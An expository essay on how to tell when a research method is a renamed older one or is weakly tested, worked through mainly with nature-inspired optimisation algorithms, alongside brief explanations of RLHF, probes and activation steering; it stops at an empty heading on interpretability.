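# Detecting relabeled and weakly validated techniques in alignment research

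## What counts as a repeat, and what counts as a weak test

AI alignment research develops methods for making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Some methods train a model, while others measure its behaviour or alter what happens inside it. A paper usually introduces each method with a name and a table of results, and the reader has to judge separately whether the method is new and whether it works. To judge novelty, the reader compares the method's parts with earlier publications, which takes searching and some algebra. Evidence that the method works comes from experiments, and its strength depends especially on what the method was compared with. The same problem exists in optimisation research, where critics have argued since about 2010 that algorithms named after animals and other natural phenomena repeat older ones.

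### Relabeling, rediscovery and reuse

Relabeling means presenting a method or concept under a new name when its working parts are already in the literature, whether or not the authors knew. The definition leaves out motive because few outsiders can establish what a research team had read, whereas anyone can compare two algorithms. If the authors did not know of the earlier work, the relabeling is an independent rediscovery. This is ordinary in a young field whose members come from several disciplines, and it may count slightly in the method's favour, since two groups reached it from different starting points.

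Reusing an old method on a new problem is different from relabeling it. Suppose a team uses logistic regression, a decades-old statistical classifier, to flag phishing messages written by a language model. If the paper calls the classifier logistic regression and claims only that it works on phishing, the team has relabeled nothing, and the finding may well be useful. If the paper calls it "Harm Boundary Learning" and presents it as a new algorithm, the claim of novelty is false, though the experiments are just as valuable.

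Plagiarism requires more than a match between two methods. ORI (2025), the US Office of Research Integrity, defines it as appropriating another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit, so a renamed algorithm could qualify. But the same regulations exclude honest error from research misconduct, and investigators have to determine whether the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly (with indifference to a known risk). A team that had never come across the older paper has relabeled the older method without plagiarising it. These regulations govern research under the US Public Health Service, so they will rarely apply directly to alignment papers, but they clearly distinguish plagiarism from unknowing repetition.

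### Four senses of "the same method"

Whether a method's working parts are already in the literature depends on what counts as the same, and there is no single standard for that. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) describes cases where people can reasonably disagree about whether two programs implement one algorithm, and argues that the intended use can affect the answer. The practical remedy is to state which sense of "same" a claim relies on. Four senses, or grades of equivalence, matter for alignment methods, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

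The strictest kind of repeat is an **identical update rule**, meaning that both methods take the same steps from the same starting point. Algebra is enough to prove it. For example, one method might lower a model's error by moving a setting *w* to *w* − 0.1*g*, where *g* is the slope of the error. A rival, "Midpoint Training", computes a trial point *w* − 0.2*g* and then moves to the average of *w* and the trial point. That average is *w* − 0.1*g*, so the two methods are the same.

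Real cases take only a little more work. Zhao, Lessard and Udell (2021), in *An automatic system to detect equivalence between iterative algorithms*, line up four published algorithms with different names and origins. One, due to Popov, keeps two points, *a* and *b*, and repeats two steps, where *F* is the slope and η the step size:

*a*ₖ₊₁ = *a*ₖ − η*F*(*b*ₖ)
*b*ₖ₊₁ = *a*ₖ₊₁ − η*F*(*b*ₖ)

Substituting one line into the other eliminates *a* and leaves *b*ₖ₊₁ = *b*ₖ − 2η*F*(*b*ₖ) + η*F*(*b*ₖ₋₁). Later researchers used this update to train image-generating networks, under the name optimistic mirror descent. However, three of the four algorithms originally included a projection, a step that moves the point back inside permitted bounds, and some of the equivalences fail when the projection is restored. Zhao and colleagues also warn that equivalent algorithms can differ in numerical stability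 and in how much computation they need, and can lead researchers to different extensions. A proof that two algorithms are equivalent therefore refutes the claim that one is a new procedure, but the new way of writing it may still be useful.

A method is a **special case** of another if some choice of settings turns the broader method into the narrower one. Suppose an old monitor blocks an answer when its toxicity score exceeds 0.8, and a new monitor blocks it when toxicity plus *c* times the answer's length exceeds 0.8. The two monitors are identical when *c* = 0, and that setting is the evidence for the match. Which method is broader matters as much as the match. Here the new monitor is broader, so the new paper still needs to show that the length term helps, for instance by rerunning its tests with *c* = 0. If the new monitor were the special case, the older paper would already contain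 it.

Methods can also share the **same optimum with unlimited data** while behaving differently in practice. Suppose two teams estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. One reports the harmful share of its sampled answers, while the other first adds two imaginary answers, one harmful and one harmless. After eight harmless answers, the plain estimate is 0% and the padded estimate is 10%. After eight million answers, the two estimates are nearly identical. This grade of equivalence requires a mathematical proof that states its assumptions, and the proof does not rule out large differences on any data set a laboratory can collect.

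The loosest grade is the **same measured results after tuning**. For example, two methods for teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests might have unrelated formulas, yet after fifty tuning runs each, both produce a model that refuses 94% of the test requests. Only experiments can support this grade, and they need equal tuning, repeated runs, and preferably several models and tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) cites a finding by the developers of the Olmo 3 model that scores on most of their tests varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points, even with the test set-up held constant. Noise of this size can produce a one-point lead by chance or hide a real difference behind an apparent tie. To establish a tie, researchers must run enough repeats to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

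### Two errors of naming

Relabeling a method produces what psychologists call a *jangle* fallacy, which gives two names to one thing. A *jingle* fallacy gives one name to two different things. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities in study specifications*, trace both terms to early work on mental testing. Thorndike described the jingle fallacy in 1904, and Kelley described the jangle fallacy in 1927, using "intelligence" and "achievement" as his example.

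Psychologists defined grit as sustained passion and perseverance for long-term goals, but critics thought it was the older trait of conscientiousness renamed. *New wine in an old bottle?* tested each component of grit separately. Perseverance proved essentially interchangeable with productiveness, an established part of conscientiousness, while consistency of interest was empirically distinct. It would therefore have been wrong to call grit as a whole either new or a repeat, which is a good reason to compare alignment methods part by part too.

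AI research has jingles as well. *Rigor in AI* (2025) observes that researchers mean several different things when they say a model "hallucinates", all of them far from the ordinary sense of perceiving something that is not there. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) describes papers that all report a measure of "bias" but track different quantities. It calls this a "jangle", but by the standard definition it is a jingle.

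Hanfstingl and colleagues propose detecting both errors from study results. Conflicting results from studies with identical specifications would suggest a jingle, while closer agreement than chance would allow between studies with different specifications would suggest a jangle. This is not yet a working tool, and the jangle signal would need care when applied to AI methods, since a test that is too easy will make any two methods look alike.

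### Four faults in a test

Validation is weak when the evidence is not enough to support the claim. Much weak validation comes from a missing baseline, unequal tuning, an unsuitable benchmark or the lack of an independent check.

A baseline is a simpler or older method run on the same task, which a new method must beat to show that it adds something. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) extracted 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph machine learning, which makes predictions about networks of linked items. Among papers reporting on Cornell, a standard data set, 57.3% contained no specialised method that matched the best known score of a plain neural network, which ignores the links. The comparison is a little harsh, because the best plain-network score may postdate the paper. Still, if such a paper leaves out the plain-network baseline, readers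 cannot tell that the links contributed nothing. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends always including a simple, well-known baseline. For a method that searches for good settings, it proposes random search with two, four or ten times the budget.

A test that includes the baseline is still weak if the baseline is poorly tuned. Most methods have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the researcher chooses before training, and a poor choice can make a good method perform badly. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Papers proposing new optimisers had reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the usual choice. But many of those papers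 had taken AdamW's settings from an old recipe, and changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a small model. Using the same settings for every optimiser would also have been unfair, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Once Wen and colleagues had tuned every optimiser carefully, none exceeded a 1.4-fold speedup over AdamW, and for models of 1.2 billion parameters the speedup shrank to about 1.1-fold.

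The problem also occurs outside optimiser research. In Ritzert's collection, 67.1% of the papers included at least one result significantly worse than a value already on record for the same method. Some of those gaps must be due to chance, since a paper contributes about 31 results on average and the analysis does not correct for multiple comparisons. Others may come from incompatible test protocols. The size of the gaps is harder to explain. In 38.5% of cases, substituting the better recorded value closed at least half the distance to the best known method. In another area, learning to act from recorded data, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that tuning could change the ranking of published baselines.

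A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can also measure the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes the proxy, the score researchers observe, from the target, the property they want the score to represent. Researchers have to measure the target separately to find a gap between the two, because a high proxy score cannot reveal one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none, and slightly under half had no reported justification or evidence of validity. The missing evidence is more damaging, because some concepts, such as fairness, have no uncontested definition for a benchmark to use. However, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) argues that scores for such concepts still create false certainty.

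An independent check can come from a second instrument or a second team. *The Proxy Presumption* examined 17 influential papers that proposed ways to measure social concepts in text. One had fully checked its measure against an independent instrument, twelve had done so in part and four not at all. The optimiser study shows why a second team matters. At about the same time, a separate comparison by Semenov and colleagues ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon, a new optimiser that did better in the tests by Wen and colleagues. The rankings probably differ because the teams processed different amounts of text per training step. Each ranking holds under its own conditions, but a reader of only one study would have taken its ranking to be general.

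Muon also shows that a technique can be new even when its claimed benefit is weakly validated. It transforms the gradient as whole matrices, while AdamW rescales each number separately, so Muon is not a relabeled AdamW. Its claimed speedup was about twofold, but Wen and colleagues measured only about 1.3-fold on small models and 1.1-fold on the largest they trained when they compared it with a carefully tuned AdamW. AdamW itself is old by the field's standards and has now been tested very thoroughly.

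### How the methods under dispute work

Many of the alignment methods in dispute change how a language model learns. Lambert describes the standard sequence. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, still by next-token prediction. The recipe that became standard in 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples.

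Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

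The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained too hard against it can end up with high scores and poor answers. RLHF therefore usually maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the trained model and average the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to them. The number β sets the price of moving. Take a model that gives a good answer (reward 1) and a bad one (reward 0) equally often. With β = 1, the best compromise is to give the good answer about 73% of the time; with β = 0.1, nearly always. Since methods differ in how far they move the model, a comparison that reports reward and omits KL is incomplete.

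Other methods work on a model that has already been trained. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. To look for a representation of truth, for example, a researcher records the activations for a thousand true and a thousand false statements, then fits one weight per number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information that distinguishes true from false in that data, though the model may not use it.

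Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. In one common version, which Lambert describes for personality traits, researchers average the activations for answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average for answers that avoid it. The difference gives a direction, and they add a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model generates. A positive multiple strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, the researchers have shown that the direction can influence its output, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish.

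## Do nature-themed optimisation algorithms repeat older ones?

Optimisation researchers have argued over renamed methods for more than fifteen years. They have learned how to show that a method repeats an older one, and what questions that leaves open. The dispute is about metaheuristics, which are general methods for finding good solutions when checking every possibility would take too long. For example, a company with forty deliveries has far more possible routes than any computer could check. A metaheuristic starts with a few routes, keeps altering and combining them, and returns the best one it finds, though a better one may exist.

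Several of the field's main ideas came from nature. Simulated annealing (1983) imitates the controlled cooling of metal or glass. It sometimes accepts a worse solution so that it can escape from solutions that are good only compared with their neighbours, and it does this less often as a setting called the temperature falls. Evolutionary algorithms and ant colony optimisation also began as analogies. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, a fierce attack on metaphor-based research, accepts that all three added new ideas. Critics object to later algorithms named after wolves, bats, fireflies, cuckoos and jazz musicians. Part-by-part comparisons show that the most cited of these consist largely of older components. However, few are exact copies, and most of the several hundred on record have probably never been examined this way.

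### From harmony search to more than 500 algorithms

Zong Woo Geem and colleagues introduced harmony search in 2001 and modelled it on jazz musicians playing together. They call a candidate solution a harmony, the value of one variable a note, and the stored set of solutions the harmony memory. Lones (2020), in *Mitigating Metaphors*, describes the procedure in general terms. Each round builds one new solution. For every variable, the algorithm either draws a random value or copies the value from a randomly chosen stored solution and changes it slightly. The new solution replaces the worst stored one if it is better.

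In 2010 Dennis Weyland argued that harmony search is a special case of an evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm that Rechenberg had proposed in 1973. Weyland had in mind the version written (μ + 1), which keeps μ solutions, adds one new solution per round and then discards the worst. Without the musical terms, the parts line up like this:

| Harmony search | What happens | Evolution strategy |
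|---|---|---|
| Harmony memory | The algorithm stores a set of solutions | Population of μ parents |
| Taking a note from memory | It copies one variable from a stored solution | Recombination |
| Adjusting the pitch | It changes the copied value slightly | Mutation |
| Playing a random note | It draws a new value from the whole range | Mutation that ignores the old value |
| Updating the memory | The worst solution drops out | (μ + 1) survival selection |

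Geem replied the same year. Sörensen quotes the weakest line of the reply, in which Geem reports looking for the (μ + 1) version on Wikipedia and not finding it. One of Geem's better arguments was that harmony search was meant for discrete choices, such as the order in which to visit cities, while evolution strategies were meant for continuous quantities. This may explain why the overlap went unnoticed, but methods first meant for different problems can still have the same steps.

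Geem also argued that harmony search's steps differ from those of evolution strategies. In a standard introduction to evolution strategies, the (μ + 1) version picks two parents at random and combines them, whereas harmony search never picks parents. The objection holds against that two-parent version. But *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms* (Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle, 2022) defines recombination as combining the information of two or more parents. If every stored solution can serve as a parent, copying each variable from any of them is also recombination. Harmony search is therefore a special case of the broad family of evolution strategies, though not of the textbook version Geem looked up. Geem evidently did not know this literature, so harmony search was also an independent rediscovery.

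Weyland's paper did little to slow the method's spread. A Google Scholar search for "harmony search" returned somewhat over 500 results for Weyland in 2010 and almost 3,000 for Sörensen two years later. Some of those papers may have been critical, but the growth suggests that the field had not accepted Weyland's criticism.

Sörensen blames the way the field judges papers. Reviewers reward a method for beating earlier results and seldom ask why it works, so researchers tune their settings until they get good results on the standard test problems. Some even tune the seed of the random number generator. One example is the design of water distribution networks, Geem's main research area. De Corte and Sörensen reviewed the algorithms that researchers had applied to it, including genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and a hybrid of particle swarms with harmony search. The most complicated took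 almost seven pages to explain, and the tests used three or four very small networks. None of the algorithms outperformed a simple procedure that fits in one paragraph, a baseline the earlier papers had left out.

Researchers were giving new names to small changes before animal-themed algorithms appeared. *A History of Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover, 2017) gives the example of threshold accepting (1990), a simplified form of simulated annealing, and two later methods, the great deluge method and record-to-record travel (both 1993). The later two differed from threshold accepting only in the rule for accepting a new solution, yet researchers treated all three as separate methods. This kind of relabeling doesn't require a metaphor, but a metaphor makes the overlap between methods harder to see.

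The Evolutionary Computation Bestiary, a catalogue of metaphor-based algorithms kept by Felipe Campelo and Claus Aranha, listed over 200 when Lones consulted it in October 2019. In their 2026 comment *Beyond metaphors*, Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo write that more than 500 such algorithms have been published, and that the number has kept growing steadily since an open letter asked journal editors to intervene. The two counts come from different lists, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

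The 2026 comment names 15 algorithms that researchers have compared directly with existing methods and found to be minor variations on them or close to equivalent. Applying that finding to the rest of the 500 is an extrapolation. Critics chose famous algorithms to analyse, and one with only a handful of citations could be more derivative or an overlooked original.

### Comparing algorithms part by part

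To compare two algorithms part by part, a researcher sets the metaphor aside, writes each step in the field's ordinary notation and looks for every component in earlier publications. The researcher lists any unmatched components separately, because they determine whether the algorithm is new. In 2022, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues did this for six highly cited algorithms from the Bestiary, discussing each metaphor only after the mathematics. They concluded that five of the six use ideas from particle swarm optimisation and that the sixth, the antlion optimizer, uses ideas from evolution strategies.

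Particle swarm optimisation, which Kennedy and Eberhart published in 1995, is itself a metaphor-based method, inspired by flocks of birds and shoals of fish. It moves a set of candidate solutions, called particles, through the space of possible answers. Each particle has a position *x* and a velocity *v*, and remembers the best position it has visited, *p*. In the simplest version it also has access to the best position that any particle has found, *g*. The standard rule is

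new *v* = *wv* + *c*₁*r*₁(*p* − *x*) + *c*₂*r*₂(*g* − *x*)
new *x* = *x* + new *v*

The first term keeps the particle moving in its old direction, and the other two pull it towards its own best position and the swarm's. The numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random, and the designer chooses *w*, *c*₁ and *c*₂. A simplified version, accelerated particle swarm optimisation, does without the velocity and the personal best:

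new *x* = (1 − β)*x* + β*g* + α(ε − ½)

Here β is the strength of the attraction to the best position. The last term is a random step whose size depends on α, with ε drawn between 0 and 1.

In Xin-She Yang's firefly algorithm, better solutions are brighter fireflies, and each firefly moves towards every brighter one in turn. To move towards a brighter firefly at position *y*, a distance *d* away, it applies the rule

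new *x* = *x* + β₀e^(−γ*d*²)(*y* − *x*) + α(ε − ½)

The absorption coefficient γ determines how quickly the attraction fades with distance, as light fades in fog. Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026), in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, set out how this turns into the swarm rule. If γ is zero, the exponential equals 1 at every distance, so the attraction is simply β₀. If the best solution *g* is also the only attractor, the rule becomes

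new *x* = *x* + β(*g* − *x*) + α(ε − ½),

and multiplying out the bracket gives the accelerated swarm rule exactly.

If a firefly is at position 4, the best solution is at 0, the attraction is 0.5 and the random nudge is 0.1, the firefly rule gives 4 + 0.5 × (0 − 4) + 0.1 = 2.1. The swarm rule gives the same result, 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 = 2.1. The two rules agree for any other numbers too, so they meet the strictest grade of equivalence, an identical update rule. This applies only to a restricted version of the firefly algorithm.

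Both restrictions matter. With γ at 0.1 instead of zero, the attraction over a distance of 4 falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, and the firefly moves to 3.7 instead of 2.1. Assuming a single attractor changes the algorithm more deeply, since the original firefly moves towards every brighter one. Suppose γ is zero, a third firefly sits at 3, and 0 is still the best position. Without the random nudges, the firefly at 4 first goes halfway to 3, reaching 3.5, and then halfway to 0, reaching 1.75. The accelerated swarm rule takes it straight to 2. Setting γ to zero is an ordinary choice of parameter, but making a firefly move only towards the brightest one requires rewriting the algorithm, because no value of γ has that effect.

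The reduction also doesn't show whose method came first. Fister and colleagues cite the same 2008 book by Yang for both the firefly algorithm and accelerated particle swarm optimisation, so the reduction connects two methods described by one author. To show that the firefly algorithm repeats other people's work, a critic needs evidence from the wider swarm literature.

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues matched the original algorithm to three variants of particle swarm optimisation. The basic step of the simple dynamic particle swarms that Peña published in 2008 is to move a particle part of the way towards a chosen point. Extrapolation particle swarm optimisation, from 2007, uses an attraction that follows an exponential function. The main idea of the fully informed particle swarm, from 2004, is to let many neighbours influence a particle instead of only the best one.

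Two differences remain. Fireflies respond only to brighter neighbours, and their attraction depends on distance, whereas in the extrapolation variant it depends on the difference in solution quality. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues call the second difference minor, but Lones gives it more weight. In an ordinary swarm, a particle takes bigger steps towards more distant particles, while a firefly takes smaller ones, so fireflies interact mainly with those nearby. This could help when a problem has several separate regions of good solutions, although Lones doubts whether it works better than the remedies swarm researchers already had.

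Camacho-Villalón and colleagues head their comparison "The firefly algorithm is PSO", but they show only that the algorithm combines parts from earlier swarm algorithms and adds at least one altered part. The altered part would be easy to test by running the algorithm with γ at zero and again at its usual value. Peña's swarms and Yang's book both appeared in 2008, so independent rediscovery of the component they share is at least as likely as borrowing.

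### Grey wolf and cuckoo search

The grey wolf optimizer is the most cited of the six algorithms, with 8,468 citations by June 2022. It moves every solution by reference to the three best in the current round, which it calls the alpha, beta and delta wolves. For each of these leaders, at position *b*, it computes a point

*s* = *b* − *A* × |*Cb* − *x*|

where *C* is random between 0 and 2, and *A* is random within limits that shrink from ±2 to zero during the run. The average of the three points becomes the new position.

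Camacho-Villalón and colleagues compare this with a 2011 standard version of particle swarm optimisation, which also averages three points. In that version, the points come from the particle's current position, its best position and its neighbourhood's best position. The algorithm then draws a random point from a sphere around the average. The grey wolf optimizer uses three shared leaders and takes the average as the new position. Its averaging step matches a recombination rule from the simple dynamic swarms, extended from two particles to three.

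The two update rules overlap substantially but are not identical, because the algorithms average different points. This difference probably matters in practice, since drawing every solution towards the same three leaders discourages exploration. An early version of the algorithm got stuck for this reason, so its designers added the random factor *A*. In 2022, a heading by Camacho-Villalón and colleagues stated that the optimizer is particle swarm optimisation (PSO), while their 2026 comment describes its behaviour as "remarkably similar" to PSO. The later, weaker wording fits the evidence better.

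The moth-flame and whale optimization algorithms are a clearer case of one formula under two names. The whale algorithm, from 2016, models the spiral of bubbles that humpback whales make around their prey with exactly the equation that the moth-flame algorithm had used a year earlier for the flight of moths around a lamp. Mirjalili was an author of both papers, and Camacho-Villalón and colleagues note that the whale paper does not mention that the equations are the same.

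Cuckoo search, from 2009, treats solutions as eggs in nests. In each round it replaces a poor solution with either a random one or one reached from another solution by a Lévy flight, a random walk in which most steps are short and a few are very long. The 2026 comment classifies cuckoo search as a variation of evolution strategies with a component from differential evolution, a 1990s method that builds new solutions from the differences between existing ones.

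Lones judges cuckoo search more favourably, and considers its Lévy random walks one of the more interesting mechanisms in recent nature-inspired algorithms, with no real counterpart in the particle swarm literature. But evolution strategies mutate solutions by adding random numbers, and the 2022 analysis lists the Lévy distribution among the usual sources of those numbers. A component that seems new compared with particle swarm methods can therefore be familiar from evolution strategies. A judgement of novelty is only as reliable as the search for precedents, which has to cover every family that could contain them.

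Camacho-Villalón and colleagues think the field should stop designing metaheuristics by hand. They recommend software libraries that store each component as a separate module, and programs that try out combinations and tune the results. A designer who works this way can see which modules already exist and would have to justify adding a new movement rule. Large language models have also begun to write metaheuristics, some competitive with the best existing ones. Using them could help designers avoid repeating older algorithms, or it could lead to repeats being produced much faster.

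People on both sides of this dispute have an interest in its outcome. Marco Dorigo, who co-wrote both critical papers, invented ant colony optimisation, which the 2026 comment classes as truly novel, and the critics' group develops software of the kind it recommends. Iztok Fister and Iztok Fister Jr, who co-wrote the 2026 comparison framework, also wrote a 2013 review of nature-inspired algorithms with Yang, who created the firefly and bat algorithms and co-created cuckoo search. Readers can check the algebra themselves, but judgements such as "minor difference" deserve some caution.

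### Benchmarks with the optimum in the centre

An algorithm made of old parts could still be worth having if the combination worked better. Lones reviewed 32 of the most cited nature-themed algorithms and found that almost all had outperformed the methods they were compared with in the papers that introduced them. They cannot all be better than one another in general, but each may well be better on some problems, so the result depends on which problems and competing methods are chosen. The 2026 comment criticises the use of outdated or badly tuned competing methods and easy tests.

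A flaw in the tests can make an algorithm look much better than it is. Many standard test functions have their optimum, the best possible solution, at the exact centre of the search space, usually the point where every variable is zero. Some algorithms drift towards that point or settle there unusually easily, whatever function they are working on. Researchers call this centre bias. Such an algorithm does well on these test functions because their optimum happens to be at the centre.

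The grey wolf rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the leaders and a follower have all gathered at one position, *p*. The term |*Cb* − *x*| then equals |*C* − 1| × |*p*|. If the optimum is at 0 and they have gathered there, this term is zero, so they don't move and the algorithm returns an almost perfect answer. If the optimum is at 50 and they have gathered there, the term can be as large as 50, and it keeps moving them away until *A* has shrunk to nearly zero. The algorithm's precision therefore depends on where the optimum is, even though moving it from 0 to 50 changes only the problem's coordinates.

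Jakub Kudela drew attention to the problem in 2022 with *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence. In a follow-up, *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), Kudela examined 90 methods from 1987 to 2022 and found centre bias in 47 of them. The earliest of the 47 dated from 2012, and the fault had become very common in the most recent years. Researchers can easily control for this bias by shifting each function so that its optimum lies away from the centre. An unbiased method should do equally well before and after the shift.

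Centre bias is a fault of validation and does not show whether an algorithm is original. But when a biased algorithm is tested on centred functions, excellent results are no evidence of search ability, so they cannot support the common defence that the algorithm performs well even if its parts are old.

Part-by-part comparison takes an expert days or weeks for each algorithm, so nobody is likely to apply it to all 500. Experiments can cover more algorithms. In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (2024), Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues ran 294 implementations on one standard suite of test functions and examined how the comparison changed with the number of evaluations allowed and the performance measure. A common test of this size prevents each author from choosing favourable problems and competing algorithms. It can also identify algorithms that deserve a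 closer look. But a ranking cannot replace the comparison of parts, because two different algorithms can get the same score and a good algorithm can score badly if it is poorly implemented.

### How much is new

Lones gives the fairest overall account of the algorithms, aiming to describe them in ordinary terms without attacking or promoting them. The survey covers 32 algorithms from 2000 onwards, each with at least 200 citations. Lones lists 18 as clearly resembling particle swarm optimisation, in that a population of search points move towards one another by adding and subtracting positions. Most of the others resemble evolution strategies or other evolutionary algorithms.

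Lones distinguishes between new metaheuristic algorithms and new metaheuristic frameworks, which are often confused in this dispute. An algorithm is a specific procedure, and changing one operator or combining two existing methods is enough to make a new one. A framework is a general approach, such as particle swarm optimisation, from which people derive many algorithms. By this standard, nearly all of the 32 are new algorithms, but it is hard to argue that any of them is a new framework.

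A closer comparison with the swarm literature revealed few entirely new ideas. It also showed that particle swarm researchers had not always been first, which critics tend to leave out. They had explored some ideas earlier, some later, and some at about the same time. Lones concludes that the two communities duplicated each other's work because they did not share a vocabulary. If so, relabeling harmed both communities, since swarm researchers were also repeating ideas that they could not recognise under names taken from biology.

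Defenders of new algorithms often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no optimiser is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. They infer that different problems need different optimisers. Lones sees some value in this argument, because optimisers do differ in which problems they handle well. But the average includes vast numbers of problems without any structure that a search could use, so it is unclear how far the theorem applies to real problems. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues go further and regard the appeal to the theorem as a misunderstanding. The theorem gives no reason to prefer a new optimiser to an old one, or to describe either with a metaphor from nature.

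### Comparing search paths instead of formulas

Fister and colleagues challenge the algebraic method most directly. They consider it uncritical to declare that "algorithm A is B" without showing that the two behave alike when they run, and they built a framework to measure this similarity. They say they accept the theoretical analyses, and they do not defend the large number of new algorithms.

Their framework first runs a reference algorithm and records its behaviour as a list of 2,080 numbers. Four numbers for each of 500 rounds describe the population, such as how spread out the solutions are and how good they are on average. Four more for each of 20 solutions describe its whole path, such as the total distance travelled. The framework then runs a second algorithm from the same starting positions and tunes its settings, over 10,000 runs, to make its list as similar as possible to the reference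 list. Fister and colleagues repeated this from 151 different sets of starting positions, for a total of 1.51 million runs for each algorithm they tuned.

They measured the match by cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and compares their directions. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Fister and colleagues count two algorithms as equivalent when they differ by less than 1%, which means a score above 0.99. They call this a theorem, but it is a definition with a threshold that they chose. The main average scores were:

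| Reference algorithm | Algorithm tuned to match it | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated particle swarm | Accelerated firefly | 1.000 |
| Accelerated particle swarm | Original particle swarm | 0.976 |
| Original particle swarm | Accelerated particle swarm | 0.986 |
| Original particle swarm | Original firefly | 0.183 |
| Original particle swarm | Bat | 0.957 |
| Bat | Original particle swarm | 0.727 |

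Only the accelerated pair passed. Fister and colleagues concluded that strong equivalence is hard to achieve, at least with limited computing power, and that general claims that "A is B" are too strong.

None of this refutes the algebra, which implies that the accelerated firefly and the accelerated swarm take identical steps. Their measured similarity was perfect, and tuning recovered the same settings for both, an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.2. That is reassuring about the framework, but it was expected, since the two programs compute the same formula. To refute a proof of this kind, someone would have to find a mistake in it or show that the two algorithms diverge when given the same settings and random numbers.

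The low scores do not test the special cases, which hold only at particular settings that the tuning could not reach. Fister and colleagues let the firefly's absorption coefficient range from 0.1 to 1.0, but the reduction needs it to be zero. The 2022 analysis matches the bat algorithm's movement rule to a particle swarm with an inertia weight *w* of 1 and no attraction to the personal best, but in the experiment *w* could not exceed 0.9 and neither attraction could fall below 1.5. Fister and colleagues partly acknowledge this for the bat, writing that the two algorithms can behave equivalently if one switches off the bat's two extra components and widens the range of one swarm coefficient.

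The absorption coefficient probably explains most of the firefly algorithm's score of 0.183 as well. The test function was the sphere, a smooth ten-dimensional function whose value is minus the squared distance from the optimum. Particle swarm optimisation reached practically zero, the best possible value. The original firefly algorithm, tuned to imitate it, averaged about −6,420, or roughly 80 units from the optimum. With an absorption coefficient of 0.1, two fireflies only 10 units apart attract each other at less than a ten-thousandth of full strength. Attraction, the algorithm's main mechanism, was therefore nearly switched off, and fireflies spread over a space of that size would have wandered almost at random.

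The measure is too strict to decide whether the firefly algorithm is a version of particle swarm optimisation. Nobody disputes that original and accelerated particle swarm optimisation are closely related, yet on average they failed the test in both directions, and three machine-learning classifiers could tell their lists apart every time. The scores also depend on which algorithm serves as the reference. The bat algorithm can imitate particle swarm optimisation with a score of 0.957, but the score in the other direction is only 0.727. This difference makes sense for imitation, because only one algorithm is tuned, but equivalence should hold equally in both directions.

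Fister and colleagues are therefore measuring something close to the loosest grade of equivalence, the same measured results after tuning, but they also require the algorithms to take similar paths. Someone who runs the original firefly algorithm at ordinary settings may get very different results from those of a particle swarm, so saying that one "is" the other would mislead them. Lones had already remarked that most of these algorithms would probably follow different paths from existing ones, while finding few new ideas in them. These observations are compatible because changing the settings or one small component is enough to alter a path.

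A single component can greatly change an algorithm's performance and its similarity to other algorithms. Fister and colleagues kept the firefly algorithm's movement formula but added a selection rule that accepts a new position only if it improves on the old one. The algorithm's average result on the sphere function rose from about −6,420 to −0.0009, and its similarity to particle swarm optimisation rose from 0.18 to 0.71. The selection rule is an old idea unrelated to fireflies, and comparing only movement formulas would have missed it. The researchers' analysis of the formulas supports the critics. They found the same basic structure in all five algorithms, with an attraction to the best solution in four of them, and rejected the hypothesis that the metaphors had inspired several distinct components.

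The experiment was also narrow. It tested five algorithms and a modified firefly algorithm on one function, the sphere, in ten dimensions with populations of 20. The sphere's only optimum is at zero, so the experiment could not detect centre bias. The sphere also lacks the separate regions of good solutions where Lones thought an attraction that fades with distance might help, so the experiment could not have shown whether the firefly algorithm has a useful feature of its own.

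## Renamed ideas in interpretability research

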